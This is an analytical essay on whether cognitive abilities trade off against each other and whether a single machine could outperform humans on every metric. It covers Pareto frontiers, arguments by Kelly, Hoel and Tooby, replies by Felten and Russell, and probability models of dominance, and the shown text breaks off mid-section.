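# Whether Mental Abilities Constrain One Another, and Whether a Machine Could Beat Humans on Every Metric

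## What it means to beat humans on every metric

Intelligence covers many abilities, such as recalling facts, planning, reasoning about space and learning from mistakes, and people, animals and computer programs have them in different mixtures. Writers disagree about whether a single machine could one day exceed humans on all of them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that none would in a 2017 *Wired* essay, *The AI Cargo Cult*, which is also on his blog as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He expected machines to surpass people at many things, but wrote that "no one entity will do all we do better". Whether he is right depends largely on whether improving one ability weakens the others, strengthens them or has no effect on them.

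### Terms, and an example with two metrics

A metric is a measurable ability on which one can compare two minds. A mind's profile is the list of its scores on all the metrics under consideration. One mind dominates another when it scores higher on every metric.

Suppose there are only two metrics, recall and planning. A person scores 50 on each, which gives the profile (50, 50). Machine A's profile is (90, 10), and machine B's is (70, 60). B dominates the person because it scores higher on both metrics. Neither A nor the person dominates the other, because A scores much higher on recall but much lower on planning.

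Suppose that, with a given amount of computer memory, designers can build any mind whose two scores add up to 100 or less. The profiles that add up to exactly 100 form the frontier, which economists call the Pareto frontier. Designers can't raise one score of a mind on the frontier without lowering the other. The person and machine A are both on it. A mind at (40, 40) is inside it, so designers could improve both of its scores. Machine B's scores add up to 130, so designers can't build it without more memory or a better design.

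Along this frontier, raising recall lowers the best achievable planning score, and vice versa. This trade-off is one kind of coupling, which is any dependence between metrics, positive or negative. Metrics with no coupling are independent.

*Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI* (2018) applies the same geometry to real AI techniques and counts the resources they consume among the dimensions. Often neither of two techniques is better overall, because they cover different regions of the space. The paper also points out that users can mix systems. If one program plays half of a set of Atari games and another plays the rest, the pair reaches a point on the straight line between the two programs' points.

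Whether a machine beats humans on every metric depends on which metrics are included. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a psychologists' list of 16 broad human abilities, which runs from fluid reasoning and short-term memory to smell, touch and reaction time. To measure artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human breadth of ability), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities and drew ten domains from the rest. A program that cannot smell or handle objects might therefore beat a person on all ten domains but not on all 16 abilities. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) stresses that intelligence tests include only tasks that humans can perform. If anything, that bias makes it harder for a machine to dominate, because each added task that people do well gives it another chance to fall short, while adding tasks that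 no human can do would hardly affect the result.

### Three claims that sound alike

Writers on this subject often run together three different claims.

- Intelligence has many dimensions.
- Minds therefore cannot be ranked on one scale.
- No machine can exceed humans on all the dimensions.

The claim that intelligence has many dimensions has wide support. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a space of competencies in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model each occupy a distinct region. Kelly has since compared intelligence to a chemical compound in *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (The Technium), which includes a provisional table of 49 elements he drew up with ChatGPT's help.

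Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" has no meaning because nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. He also makes a stronger claim, predicting that no machine will exceed humans on everything. Some writers are more cautious. A passage on the website Plato and the Nerd grants that machines vastly exceed humans in some facets of intelligence, and points only to a lack of evidence, finding "scant reason to believe" that they will do so in all.

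Two lines of numbers show that many dimensions do not rule out dominance:

- Person: recall 50, planning 50.
- Machine: recall 70, planning 60.

The lack of a single ranking of minds doesn't rule out a machine that beats humans on every metric. Suppose one mind scores 90 and 10 on two metrics, and another scores 50 and 50. Ranking them requires deciding how much each metric counts, but a mind that scores 95 and 60 beats both of them on both metrics.

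The computer scientist Ed Felten made this reply to Kelly with a baseball example in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing center field takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting, but every major league center fielder is far better at the job than Felten because each of them beats him at every one of these skills. A reader objected that we know the component skills of a center fielder and can measure them, but can't do the same for intelligence. That is a good objection to any claim to have verified that a machine beats humans on every metric, but it gives no reason to think such a machine is impossible.

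To get from many dimensions to Kelly's conclusion, then, one needs a further premise about how the dimensions are coupled.

### Where coupling comes from

Some metrics conflict by definition. Kelly's list of possible minds includes one that never forgets anything, even false information. One metric could be the share of all incoming material that a mind retains, and another the share of useless material that it discards. If 40% of the material is useless, a mind that discards all of it can retain at most 60% of the total, however much memory it has. In general, if a fraction *u* of the material is useless and the mind discards a share *d* of it, the mind can retain at most 1 − *ud* of the total.

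Even so, a machine can beat a person on both counts. Suppose 60% of the information is useful, and a person retains 30% of everything and discards 80% of the useless part. That person has forgotten much that was useful. A machine that keeps exactly the useful 60% retains more in total and also discards more of the useless part. Total retention may also be the wrong thing to measure. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, a review of research on animals, acknowledges that remembering more information does not always benefit the animal.

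Scoring methods can create the same kind of opposition by accident. In *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*, Garland, Downs and Ives give the example of muscle fiber types recorded as percentages of a muscle. The percentages have to add up to 100, so a rise in one type forces a fall in at least one other. The researchers generated unrelated random numbers and converted them into shares of a whole to show how the constraint arises without any biology.

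A shared budget can also link abilities. This is a fixed stock of energy, time, compute or memory that several abilities draw on. *Metabolic shifts*, a paper on microbial cells, distinguishes two conditions that are both necessary for such a trade-off: each function needs some of the resource, and the resource is limited.

Suppose a designer gives *x* units of memory to recall and *y* units to planning, out of a total of *B*. Each unit adds one point, up to a ceiling of 100:

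recall = min(*x*, 100), planning = min(*y*, 100), with *x* + *y* ≤ *B*.

The formula for recall does not contain *y*, and the formula for planning does not contain *x*, so the two abilities are linked only by the limit on *x* + *y*.

| Budget *B* | Frontier | Best profile with equal scores | Do the metrics trade off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All profiles that add up to 100 | (50, 50) | Yes, point for point |
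| 160 | From (60, 100) to (100, 60) | (80, 80) | Yes, point for point |
| 200 or more | The single profile (100, 100) | (100, 100) | No |

With 160 units, the designer still loses a point of planning for each extra point of recall, but can now beat the person at (50, 50) on both. With 200 units, the trade-off disappears. Garland and colleagues likewise argue that a limited resource causes a trade-off in an animal only if the animal is using all of it. An animal that is active by day near the equator has about 12 hours for its activities. If it needs much less time than that, it can forage for longer without spending less time on its nest.

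*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) traces much of what is distinctive about human minds to limited time, computation and communication, limits that an AI system may or may not face. How many resources human minds have is therefore a separate question from whether machines are limited to the same amount. New abilities also don't always require more resources. According to *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, animals may acquire a new ability by repurposing existing brain areas, with no change in the brain's total energy use.

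Abilities can also depend on a shared mechanism, a single component that serves several of them. The resulting link between abilities can be positive or negative. Garland and colleagues cite testosterone, which at high levels can increase an animal's growth rate and muscle mass but also increase its parasites and reduce its care for its young. In cognition, the conflict may be over when each ability can use the mechanism. *Stress axis programming generates long-term effects on cognitive abilities in a cooperative breeder* reports evidence that flexibility in social and non-social tasks can depend on the same brain tissue. According to the paper, one shared mechanism uses less energy than several specialized ones but runs into trouble when two tasks need it at once. More resources can relieve this conflict by supporting a second mechanism.

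Different abilities in a language model seem to rely on many of the same internal dimensions. *UniCog* (2026) compared which dimensions become active when a model works on variants of a problem that involve different cognitive abilities, and found an overlap of 82% to 97% for any pair of abilities. This overlap doesn't show whether improving one ability helps or harms another, because a change to the shared dimensions could improve both, or improve one at the other's expense.

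### Correlation across minds and limits within one

A population correlation describes how two metrics vary together across a group of minds, whereas a trade-off concerns what one mind could achieve if it, or its designer, raised one metric. Garland and colleagues say that in a trade-off, one trait "cannot" increase without a decrease in another, which is a stronger claim than that it "does not".

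The best-known population correlation is the one behind *g*, the general factor that psychologists extract from many people's scores on many tests. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* observes that *g* reflects correlations among human abilities. It does not show that any human is good at everything. It also does not rule out trade-offs, because people with more resources overall may score higher on two metrics even if those metrics compete for resources within each person.

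It is also possible to infer a constraint where none exists. *Why expect trade-offs in ecology and evolution?* (2011), a post on the blog of the ecology journal *Oikos*, illustrates this with a target hit by a shotgun blast. Each hole is a possible combination of two useful, unlinked traits. If natural selection removes all but the fittest organisms, the survivors lie along the upper right edge of the blast, which almost always slopes downward. A biologist who measured them would find a negative correlation with no constraint behind it. Similarly, if the best existing AI systems each lead on something different, the pattern may only reflect which designs people have tried so far.

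Kelly's conclusion holds only if some combinations of abilities are impossible. Roff and Fairbairn (2007), in *The evolution of trade-offs*, complain that biologists use the word "constraint" too loosely, and distinguish a bias, which makes some outcomes more likely than others, from a constraint, which forbids certain combinations of traits. Only a constraint in this sense would rule out a machine that beats humans on every metric, though a bias would make one harder to find.

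### Which humans

Kelly's wording shifts between two different tests. In his prediction he writes of "all we do", but in his supporting analogy he says that no one physical machine "can beat an average human in everything he or she does". Suppose a population has three people on the frontier for a budget of 100, with scores of (50, 50), (80, 20) and (20, 80). Machine B, at (70, 60), beats their average profile of (50, 50) on both metrics, but it does not reach the best human score on either, which is 80.

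No person in the example reaches it either, since getting both scores would take 160 units. Requiring a machine to beat the best human on each metric therefore means requiring it to escape trade-offs that every individual human faces. That standard is much harder to meet, but it may well be the right one for some purposes, since an employer can hire one specialist for recall and another for planning.

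Humanity working together is even harder to beat. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that people in organizations, and people with computers, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, though institutions have blind spots of their own. The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly, compares machines with humans "as a collective" but counts only the skills useful for predicting and influencing the world. A machine could pass that test and still be worse than an average person at telling jokes.

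By Kelly's recent account, no current system passes even the easiest version of this test. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (The Technium, 2026), he wrote that language models have far more book knowledge than people but do not learn from their mistakes on the job. In another 2026 post on The Technium, he compared AIs with each other instead of with humans, and wrote that one AI will never be as smart as all AIs together. That could be true even if one machine beat every human at everything.

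### When trade-offs would block dominance

Let *M* be the set of profiles that machines can reach, and *h* the profile of the chosen humans. A machine can dominate humans exactly when some profile in *M* is higher than *h* on every metric. Trade-offs apply at the edge of *M*, where raising one score means lowering another. They rule out dominance only if *h* lies on that edge, and they allow only a small lead if *h* lies close to it. Suppose a person scores (50, 50). If a machine's two scores can total at most 100, it can't dominate that person. A limit of 102 allows (51, 51), and a limit of 160 allows (80, 80). Humans could also lie outside *M*, if no machine could match some human ability even by giving up performance on other metrics. This would also rule out dominance, but it would be a ceiling on one metric and would need its own evidence.

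The neuroscientist Erik Hoel defended a view close to Kelly's in *Superintelligence is a free lunch*. A reader of his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, raised this objection, writing that there may be a boundary where every improvement makes something else worse, and that humans "could be a long way from it". Speed also has an upper limit, yet machines can be very fast by human standards. Hoel answered that intelligence, like biological fitness, has no global peak. He may be right, but with a budget of 160 across two metrics, no profile is best either, and (80, 80) still beats (50, 50) on both. Hoel said that Einstein had superhuman intelligence compared with many people, and he distinguished this from the nearly omniscient superintelligence that he thinks is impossible.

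A machine needs only superhuman ability to beat humans on every metric, so the argument depends on how far humans are from the limits that machines face. Kelly recognized this and challenged the other side in his essay by asking, "Why can't we be at the maximum?"

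## The argument that no single machine will exceed humans at everything

Kelly had other arguments besides that challenge. His essay, dated April 25, 2017, lists five assumptions he found behind the fear of an AI takeover and counters each with a "heresy". Two of the heresies bear on whether one machine could beat people at everything: that intelligence is not a single dimension, and that neither humans nor AIs have general-purpose minds. They lead to arguments with different premises.

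### No ladder of minds

Kelly objects to a picture he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which shows intelligence as a line running from a small animal up to a genius. Kelly writes that this treats intelligence like loudness, so a machine only has to get louder than us. He compares the line to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and humans at the top. He prefers a circular chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas, which places every living species on the outer rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and humans all descend from an unbroken chain of three billion years of reproduction, so none is more evolved than the others. Kelly concludes that there is no ladder of intelligence either.

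Some researchers still place intelligence on a single line. In a Google DeepMind report, Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) describe AI developing along a "continuum of machine intelligence" that ends in what they call Universal AI.

Kelly's best-known example against the ladder is the squirrel, which can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. No person can do that, though the squirrel's other abilities are much weaker than ours. Calculators and search engines also exceed people in some respects and fall far short in others. Kelly expects engineers to add ways of thinking that exist nowhere in nature, much as they invented fixed wings and propellers instead of copying birds.

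He then compares minds with physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This comparison is more relevant to his conclusion than the squirrel is, because it concerns what designers have managed to build. But the absence of such a machine has at least two possible explanations. Combining the abilities may be hard, since the weight that steadies a crane would slow down a runner. Or there may be little demand, since a factory that needs to lift and cut things can buy a crane and a saw. The analogy supports Kelly only to the extent that the first explanation is right.

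In *Complementary Intelligence*, the game-AI researcher Julian Togelius (2026) expresses the many-dimensions view geometrically, treating each kind of intelligence as a vector with a direction as well as a length. He says AI surpassed human intelligence long ago and many times, since machines already exceed people at calculation, factual recall and much else. He also says it never will, because he thinks it extremely unlikely that any technology will have exactly the human vector.

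That may be true, but a machine can beat people on every metric without having the human vector. The person at (50, 50) and machine B at (70, 60) point in directions about four degrees apart, and B still scores higher on both metrics. Togelius goes on to imagine a sphere of capabilities that marks the greatest length any vector can reach. This amounts to a trade-off, because a mind on the surface of the sphere can only gain on one metric by losing on another. With two metrics and a radius of 100, the limit is

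recall² + planning² ≤ 100².

The person at (50, 50) has a vector of length 71, well inside the limit, and is dominated by a machine at (70, 70), whose vector has length 99. No machine could dominate a person at (71, 71), which is just about on the surface. Whether a machine can dominate humans therefore depends on the length of the human vector compared with the radius, which Togelius does not estimate.

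He also writes that people do not want an AI that has all their capabilities and is better at every one, because they want to matter. This is a reason to choose another research program, and it would be unnecessary if such a machine were impossible.

### Kelly's argument from trade-offs

Kelly's second argument applies an engineering maxim to everything made or born: "You cannot optimize every dimension. You can only have tradeoffs." He sees no evidence that thinking is exempt, so he expects a general-purpose mind to do many things passably but to be beaten at each of them by specialized agents.

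Whether a machine could beat humans on every metric depends on the trade-offs between abilities, not on the number of dimensions. Without trade-offs, a machine could lead on a thousand metrics, but severe enough trade-offs would rule out dominance on just two. Kelly's 2025 post on The Technium about a periodic table of cognition relies on the number of dimensions alone. He predicts that engineers will combine cognitive elements in different strengths and produce thousands of types of mind, but nothing in the post rules out one that has every human element in greater strength than people do.

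The maxim compares general machines with specialized machines, so applying it to people requires a further step. The earlier budget of 160 units allows a general machine at (80, 80) and specialists at (100, 60) and (60, 100). Each specialist beats the general machine at its own specialty, as Kelly says, but the general machine still beats the person at (50, 50) on both metrics.

Kelly can close this gap because he regards people as specialists too. He writes that human intelligence is a very specific type that evolved to let our species survive on this planet, and that it would be in a corner of a map of all possible minds. Togelius agrees, and suggests that we feel general only because we have built a world that fits our abilities. If people are specialists, a general machine might do worse than them at some human specialties, for the same reason that a Swiss Army knife cuts worse than a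 good kitchen knife.

But specialists reliably beat generalists only when both have similar resources and equally good designs. A current smartphone takes better pictures than the first dedicated digital cameras did, even though it also makes calls and plays music, but it is still worse in some ways than the best dedicated cameras today. Kelly would have to show that machines, like the phone compared with today's best cameras, will have no large advantage over humans in resources or design that could make up for their breadth.

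Kelly's third heresy might be another obstacle. Any computer can in principle carry out any computation, but only with unlimited memory and time. In real time the material matters, and Kelly infers that very human-like thought would require human-like tissue. If some human ability depended on thinking in exactly the human way, silicon machines might never match it, even if there were no trade-offs between abilities. But machines have often got better results than humans without using human methods. Togelius notes that chess programs beat people, who judge positions better but examine far fewer moves.

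### Hoel's organism for every environment

Erik Hoel first published his version of the argument on a personal blog in July 2017 and later republished it with an update in The Intrinsic Perspective. He thinks most of Kelly's objections follow from a choice between two frameworks. In the "deistic" framework, intelligence is one variable that runs from rocks to a godlike AI. In the evolutionary framework, being intelligent means being adapted to some small part of the space of all possible problems, and different minds occupy different niches.

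Hoel grants that the deistic view has a mathematical definition behind it. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of the Google DeepMind report, defined an agent's intelligence as its performance summed over all possible problems, with simpler problems counting for more:

intelligence = Σ (weight of problem × performance on problem).

A superintelligence would be anything with an extremely high total score across all possible problems. Hoel points out that Einstein would score poorly, because people are bad at most possible problems, such as spotting the two pixels of the same color on a television screen. A machine could have a high total without beating humans at everything, since excellent recall can make up for poor planning.

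Hoel argues that one can define a superintelligence but cannot build one. He compares it to a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than the fittest existing organism there, which one can also describe but which he says is not possible. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade, reproduce faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas.

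The analogy rests on what Hoel calls a No Free Lunch principle, which holds that adapting an organism or a neural network to one task handicaps it at others. The name comes from the no free lunch theorems about search and learning, but he chooses not to rely on them because they count every possible problem, regardless of how likely it is to come up. His principle is broader and less exact. He applies it to evolution, learning and engineering, and expects it to hold more strongly in more varied and changeable environments.

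Hoel writes that a mutation that helps in the current environment will "often, perhaps always" reduce fitness in others. If this trade-off has exceptions, a designer can look for them and combine them. Improving on every metric is impossible only if the trade-off always holds, and Hoel offers no proof that it does.

Hoel's examples also have to pass much harder tests than outperforming people. The superorganism must beat the best specialist in every environment. The mind he says nobody can construct must perform every function perfectly, including playing perfect Go and rapidly factoring immense numbers, which people cannot do either.

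A fair biological analogy would compare one organism with one other species, not with the best species at each task. The reader who thought that humans might be far from the limit similarly replied that no theorem stops humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Humans still don't dominate lizards, though, because lizards can do some things that people cannot.

Hoel's remaining argument is that even if someone built a mind that did fairly well across a broad range of problems, specialists would outcompete it by sacrificing some abilities to maximize others. He thought this was already happening to people, as neural networks replaced human generalists. Such competition could make a machine that beats humans at everything a bad investment, but not an impossible one to build. A company might never pay for a program that beats accountants at accounting and comedians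 at telling jokes if two cheaper programs would do. But this prediction requires the separate programs to be cheaper, which depends on how much skill the general one has to give up.

The same reader also objected that software can change its trade-offs from one task to the next. Suppose a machine has a budget of only 100, like the person at (50, 50). If it can devote all 100 units to recall during a memory test, and then all 100 to planning during a planning test, it scores 100 on each and beats the person on both without a bigger budget. It does need space to store both arrangements and time to switch between them, and it faces the same limit as before on a task that requires recall and planning at the same time. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes much the same reply, and adds that people can adjust their own thinking only in limited and inflexible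 ways.

In his update, Hoel concedes that individual agents can now do very well at multiple tasks without switching between separate modules, and he expects to see human-equivalent "general" AI in his lifetime. He still holds to the general principle and still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible and would contradict the lessons of evolution.

These positions are consistent, but together they give little support to the claim that no machine will exceed humans at everything. If "human-equivalent" means roughly equal to people on each metric, a machine would need only a modest further gain on each to surpass them on all. Hoel's principle would prevent this only if the limit happened to lie almost exactly at the human level. If "human-equivalent" means equal to people on average, with strengths making up for weaknesses, the update leaves the question open.

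### Tooby's iron law

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, made a similar argument two years before Kelly's essay. He wrote *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) in response to a question from the website Edge about machines that think. Tooby's law is that a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence will not simply appear once a machine has enough transistors.

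His reason is that the universe has far more structure than any brain or computer can represent. Evolution therefore found shortcuts that fit in a brain and work by discarding nearly all the available information. For example, a program for judging which foods might carry disease keeps information relevant to contagion and discards information relevant to other things, such as spatial relations. Each program does well in its own domain because it ignores everything else.

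Tooby applies the law to single programs, which he calls "idiot savants", and describes minds as bundles of many such programs. Combining programs with different strengths expands the range of problems a mind handles well and shrinks the range it handles badly, though that range never disappears. According to Tooby, this is how evolution built human intelligence.

Tooby's law allows for a machine that does better than people on every problem they handle well, provided it has enough good programs. The machine would still be stupid about something, but that could be something people are stupid about too. Tooby expects that evolution has explored only a tiny part of the possible programs, and he sees no limit to how many new ones engineers might add.

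Tooby's argument may be strongest on the problems that come from combining many programs in one mind. The mind has to work out which program to trust on which problem. The programs may store information in different formats, which then has to be translated between them. They can also prompt incompatible actions. Halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, Tooby saw the drop and became terrified of falling when he needed to keep moving to reach safety. If such conflicts grew quickly with each added program, adding more would eventually make the whole mind worse. Tooby doesn't estimate how many programs that would take, and human minds evolved to contain a great many.

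Tooby's prediction about scale looks weaker now. Togelius, who shares his dislike of the idea of general intelligence, attributes the success of neural networks largely to more data and computing power, which make larger networks possible. Hoel's concession about multi-task agents also weakens the prediction. A defender of the iron law could answer that a large network learns many specialized programs during training and is therefore still a bundle. That may be right, but engineers can then get the bundle by scaling up one system, which Tooby thought they could not.

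### What the replies establish

In his reply, Ed Felten uses a center fielder who beats him at every component skill to show that "better at everything" makes sense for an activity with many dimensions. Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) had made a related point in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody released on April 1, a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. It argues that machines can never be larger than humans because largeness could mean height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, so any machine will surely be larger on some metrics and smaller on others. The argument fails because a cargo ship is larger than a person on all of them.

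Neither example shows that a machine could dominate people in intelligence. Height, volume and weight tend to rise together because adding material to an object usually increases more than one of them. Felten's baseball skills are presumably far below the limit of what a human body can do, so a professional can beat him at each one. If he had been the fastest runner, the strongest thrower and the best hitter in the league, perhaps no center fielder would dominate him.

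In his post for Princeton's CITP, Felten also predicted that if machine intelligence remains multi-dimensional, machines will pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than at a single moment. Kelly could accept this about machines as a class, since a chess program, a translator and a route planner could each pass people in one dimension without any of them passing people in all three. A single machine could pass people in all three only if it kept its earlier gains as it made new ones, and a severe enough trade-off between abilities would prevent that.

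The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Kelly differently in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article adapted from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. Russell accepts that intelligence has many facets, and says it is quite meaningless to compare the intelligence of the Go program AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. He mentions that a machine might exceed humans in every relevant dimension, but calls this a rather strong assumption and argues that his case doesn't depend on it.

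Russell writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. He calls this "cold comfort" to chimpanzees and other species that survive only because we let them, and to those we have already wiped out. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of *Human Compatible* takes the passage to show that Kelly's argument proves too much, since calling humans smarter than chimps is meaningful for all practical purposes.

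Russell's example, like Kelly's squirrel example, supports Kelly on the narrower question of dominance. If Russell is right about short-term memory, humans do not dominate chimpanzees, despite an enormous advantage in other abilities.

But Kelly wrote his essay to answer people who fear that AI will take over, and Russell's reply seriously weakens that answer. One species can control the fate of another while scoring lower on some metrics. A machine like that would be closer to what *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, citing the philosopher Susan Schneider, calls "savant" AI, which is superhuman in restricted areas and far below people in others. Russell's comparison does not show which abilities such a machine would need to gain power over people, or whether anyone will build it. But it does mean that Kelly's prediction, even if true, would not be enough to show that people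 are safe.

### Whether trade-offs bind at the human level

Kelly ends his essay by saying that he could be wrong. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI at greater than zero but considers it highly unlikely, mostly because he finds no evidence that the limits of intelligence lie far above us. That is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes they do, but it gives no reason to think that the limits are close.

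Chess programs and calculators far exceed people at single tasks, which shows that people are far from the ceiling on those metrics. But people could still be on the frontier, as the person at (50, 50) was alongside machine A at (90, 10), so these examples don't settle whether a single machine could exceed humans at everything.

Hoel did cite evidence about combinations of abilities. Networks trained on one task were notoriously hard to adapt to another, and in a study by Togelius no program did well across a whole selection of computer games. But those programs were simple and had far less breadth than humans. A trade-off among them reflects the limits of a particular kind of design at the time, and Hoel himself says later agents have moved past it. To support his conclusion, or Kelly's, someone would have to find a trade-off that persists when designers add computing power and improve the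 design, and that prevents a single machine from overtaking people on one ability without falling behind them on another.

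## What follows if abilities vary independently

Kelly's conclusion depends on abilities trading off against each other. The simplest alternative is that they don't affect each other. Machines could then overtake people on one metric at a time, as Ed Felten expected in his reply to Kelly on the CITP blog. A machine already ahead at recall would stay ahead while its designers worked on its planning. The probability that such a machine beats people on every metric depends on how its scores are produced.

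### Minds picked at random

Suppose that a machine is no better than people on average. Its scores are a random draw from the same distribution as human scores, and each score is independent of the others. On any one metric, the machine is as likely to beat a randomly chosen person as to lose, so its chance of winning is 1/2. Its chance of winning on two metrics is 1/4, and on *d* metrics it is

P(machine dominates person) = (1/2)^*d*.

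For ten metrics, the machine's chance of dominating the person is 1 in 1,024. The person is equally unlikely to dominate the machine, so in 1,022 cases out of 1,024 neither dominates. Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues use the same formula in *From Gaussian to stable and back* (2026), and note that results of this kind don't depend on the shape of the distributions, as long as the metrics are independent and the scores continuous. Stretching a metric's scale doesn't change who is ahead.

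The chance that a random machine beats a person on all ten metrics depends on the person's scores. It is 35% (0.9^10) for someone at the 10th percentile on every metric and one in ten billion (0.1^10) for someone at the 90th percentile on every metric.

If the metrics move together perfectly, whoever wins on one wins on all of them, so the chance of winning on all of them stays at 1/2 however many there are. Having many metrics makes dominance rare only to the extent that they vary separately.

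This explains why Kelly's animals are hard to rank. Suppose the scores of a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus on ten metrics were independent random draws. Any one animal would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating a given other on all ten. There are 12 such pairings, counting each direction separately, so the chance that any animal dominates another is at most 12 in 1,024, or about 1%. We should therefore expect no clear ranking even if no ability weakened another.

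### How many minds are undominated

A mind is undominated if no other mind in its group beats it on every metric. Statisticians call such cases "admissible points" and have studied their number since at least *On the distribution of the number of admissible points* (Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel, 1966).

Take 1,000 random minds and two independent metrics, and line the minds up by recall, best first. The first mind is undominated. The second is undominated if it beats the first at planning, which has a chance of 1/2. The third has to beat both of the minds ahead of it at planning, which has a chance of 1/3, and so on down the line. The expected number of undominated minds is therefore

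1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5.

The same method works for more metrics. Nobody behind the *u*-th mind in the line can dominate it, because they are all worse at recall. It is undominated if none of the minds ahead of it beats it on all of the remaining *d* − 1 metrics. If *K*(*d*, *n*) is the expected number of undominated minds among *n*, the chance of this is *K*(*d* − 1, *u*)/*u*. Adding up these chances gives a recurrence:

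*K*(*d*, *n*) = *K*(*d* − 1, 1)/1 + *K*(*d* − 1, 2)/2 + … + *K*(*d* − 1, *n*)/*n*, with *K*(1, *n*) = 1.

Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give an equivalent recurrence for the chance that a single mind is undominated. For 1,000 minds it leads to these numbers:

| Independent metrics | Expected undominated minds out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
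| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 7 | 401 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | about 999 |

With only a few metrics, few minds are undominated, and their number grows slowly with the size of the group. A group of a million has about 14 of them on two metrics and 104 on three. For a fixed number of metrics *d* and a very large group of *n* minds, the expected number is close to (ln *n*)^(*d* − 1) / (*d* − 1)!, a rule that *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) traces to the 1966 paper and later work.

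With many metrics, almost everyone is undominated. According to Jacobovic and Zuk, this happens once the number of metrics passes ln *n* for a group of *n* minds, or about 7 metrics for 1,000 minds. Ilienko and Jin find a higher threshold, about 2.885 ln *n*, above which usually no mind dominates another. For 1,000 minds, that is about 20 metrics. This threshold rises slowly with group size because doubling the group roughly quadruples the number of pairs, while each extra metric halves the chance that a given mind dominates another, so two extra metrics offset the doubling. For eight billion people the threshold would be about 66 metrics, though in practice it would be higher because people's scores on different mental tests are not independent.

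With coarser scores, it takes more tests before most minds are unbeaten. Jacobovic and Zuk also consider pass/fail tests, and count a mind as beaten if another mind passes every test that it passes. If half of all minds pass each test, the number of tests needed for 1,000 minds rises from 7 to about 20.

Trade-offs also produce many undominated minds. *Skyline Operator on Anti-correlated Distributions* (Shang and Kitsuregawa, 2013) studies this for database searches, such as one for hotels that are cheap and close to the beach. One case of its model is equivalent to spreading minds evenly over all profiles whose scores add up to 100 or less. Out of 1,000 minds, about 55 are then undominated on two metrics and 242 on three, compared with 7.5 and 28.8 under independence. But independence also gives 157 undominated minds on five metrics and about 270 on six. Someone who finds many undominated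 minds therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the abilities trade off or there are more independent abilities than expected.

### Raising the machine's average

Engineers don't draw machines from the human distribution, and they can make later machines better on average than earlier ones. Suppose a person's scores are fixed at 50 on every metric, and a machine's scores are scattered around a higher average. Let *m* be the machine's average lead, measured in standard deviations of its own scores (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). If the scores follow a normal distribution, the machine's chance of winning on one metric is Φ(*m*), the share of a normal distribution that lies below *m* standard deviations above its mean. If the metrics are independent, its chance of winning on all of them is

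P(machine dominates person) = Φ(*m*)^*d*.

To have an even chance of winning on all ten metrics, the machine must win each one with a probability of 0.933, which requires a lead of 1.50. The required lead rises to 2.46 for 100 metrics, 3.20 for 1,000 and about 4.83 for a million. Going from ten metrics to 1,000 only roughly doubles it.

| Lead *m* | Wins on all of 10 metrics | Wins on all of 100 | Wins on all of 1,000 |
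|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | under 0.1% | almost never |
| 2 | 79% | 10% | almost never |
| 3 | 99% | 87% | 26% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

The size of this lead in points depends on how uneven the machine's scores are. If they have a standard deviation of 10 points, the machine needs an average of 65 for an even chance of beating the person on all of ten metrics, and 82 for all of 1,000. If the standard deviation is 20 points, it needs 80 and 114, and the scale may not go up to 114. Designers can therefore get closer to dominance by raising the average or by making the scores more even.

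A machine can also be far ahead overall and still be almost certain to lose on at least one metric. With a lead of 1.5 on 100 metrics, it wins about 93 of them on average, but its chance of winning all 100 is about 1 in 1,000. Someone who watched a series of such machines would keep finding that each one failed to match humans on something, as Kelly predicts, even though no trade-off caused the losses.

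Comparing the machine with stronger humans also raises the average score it needs. The best of 1,000 people on a normally distributed metric typically scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the average person. If the machine's scores vary as much as human scores do, its average must be about 4.7 standard deviations above the average person's for it to have an even chance of beating a score that high on every one of ten metrics.

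### When scores move together

Independence is an extreme assumption. A design that is better than expected at recall may also tend to be better than expected at planning. People's abilities correlate, though a comment under *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out that the correlation need not exist in AIs.

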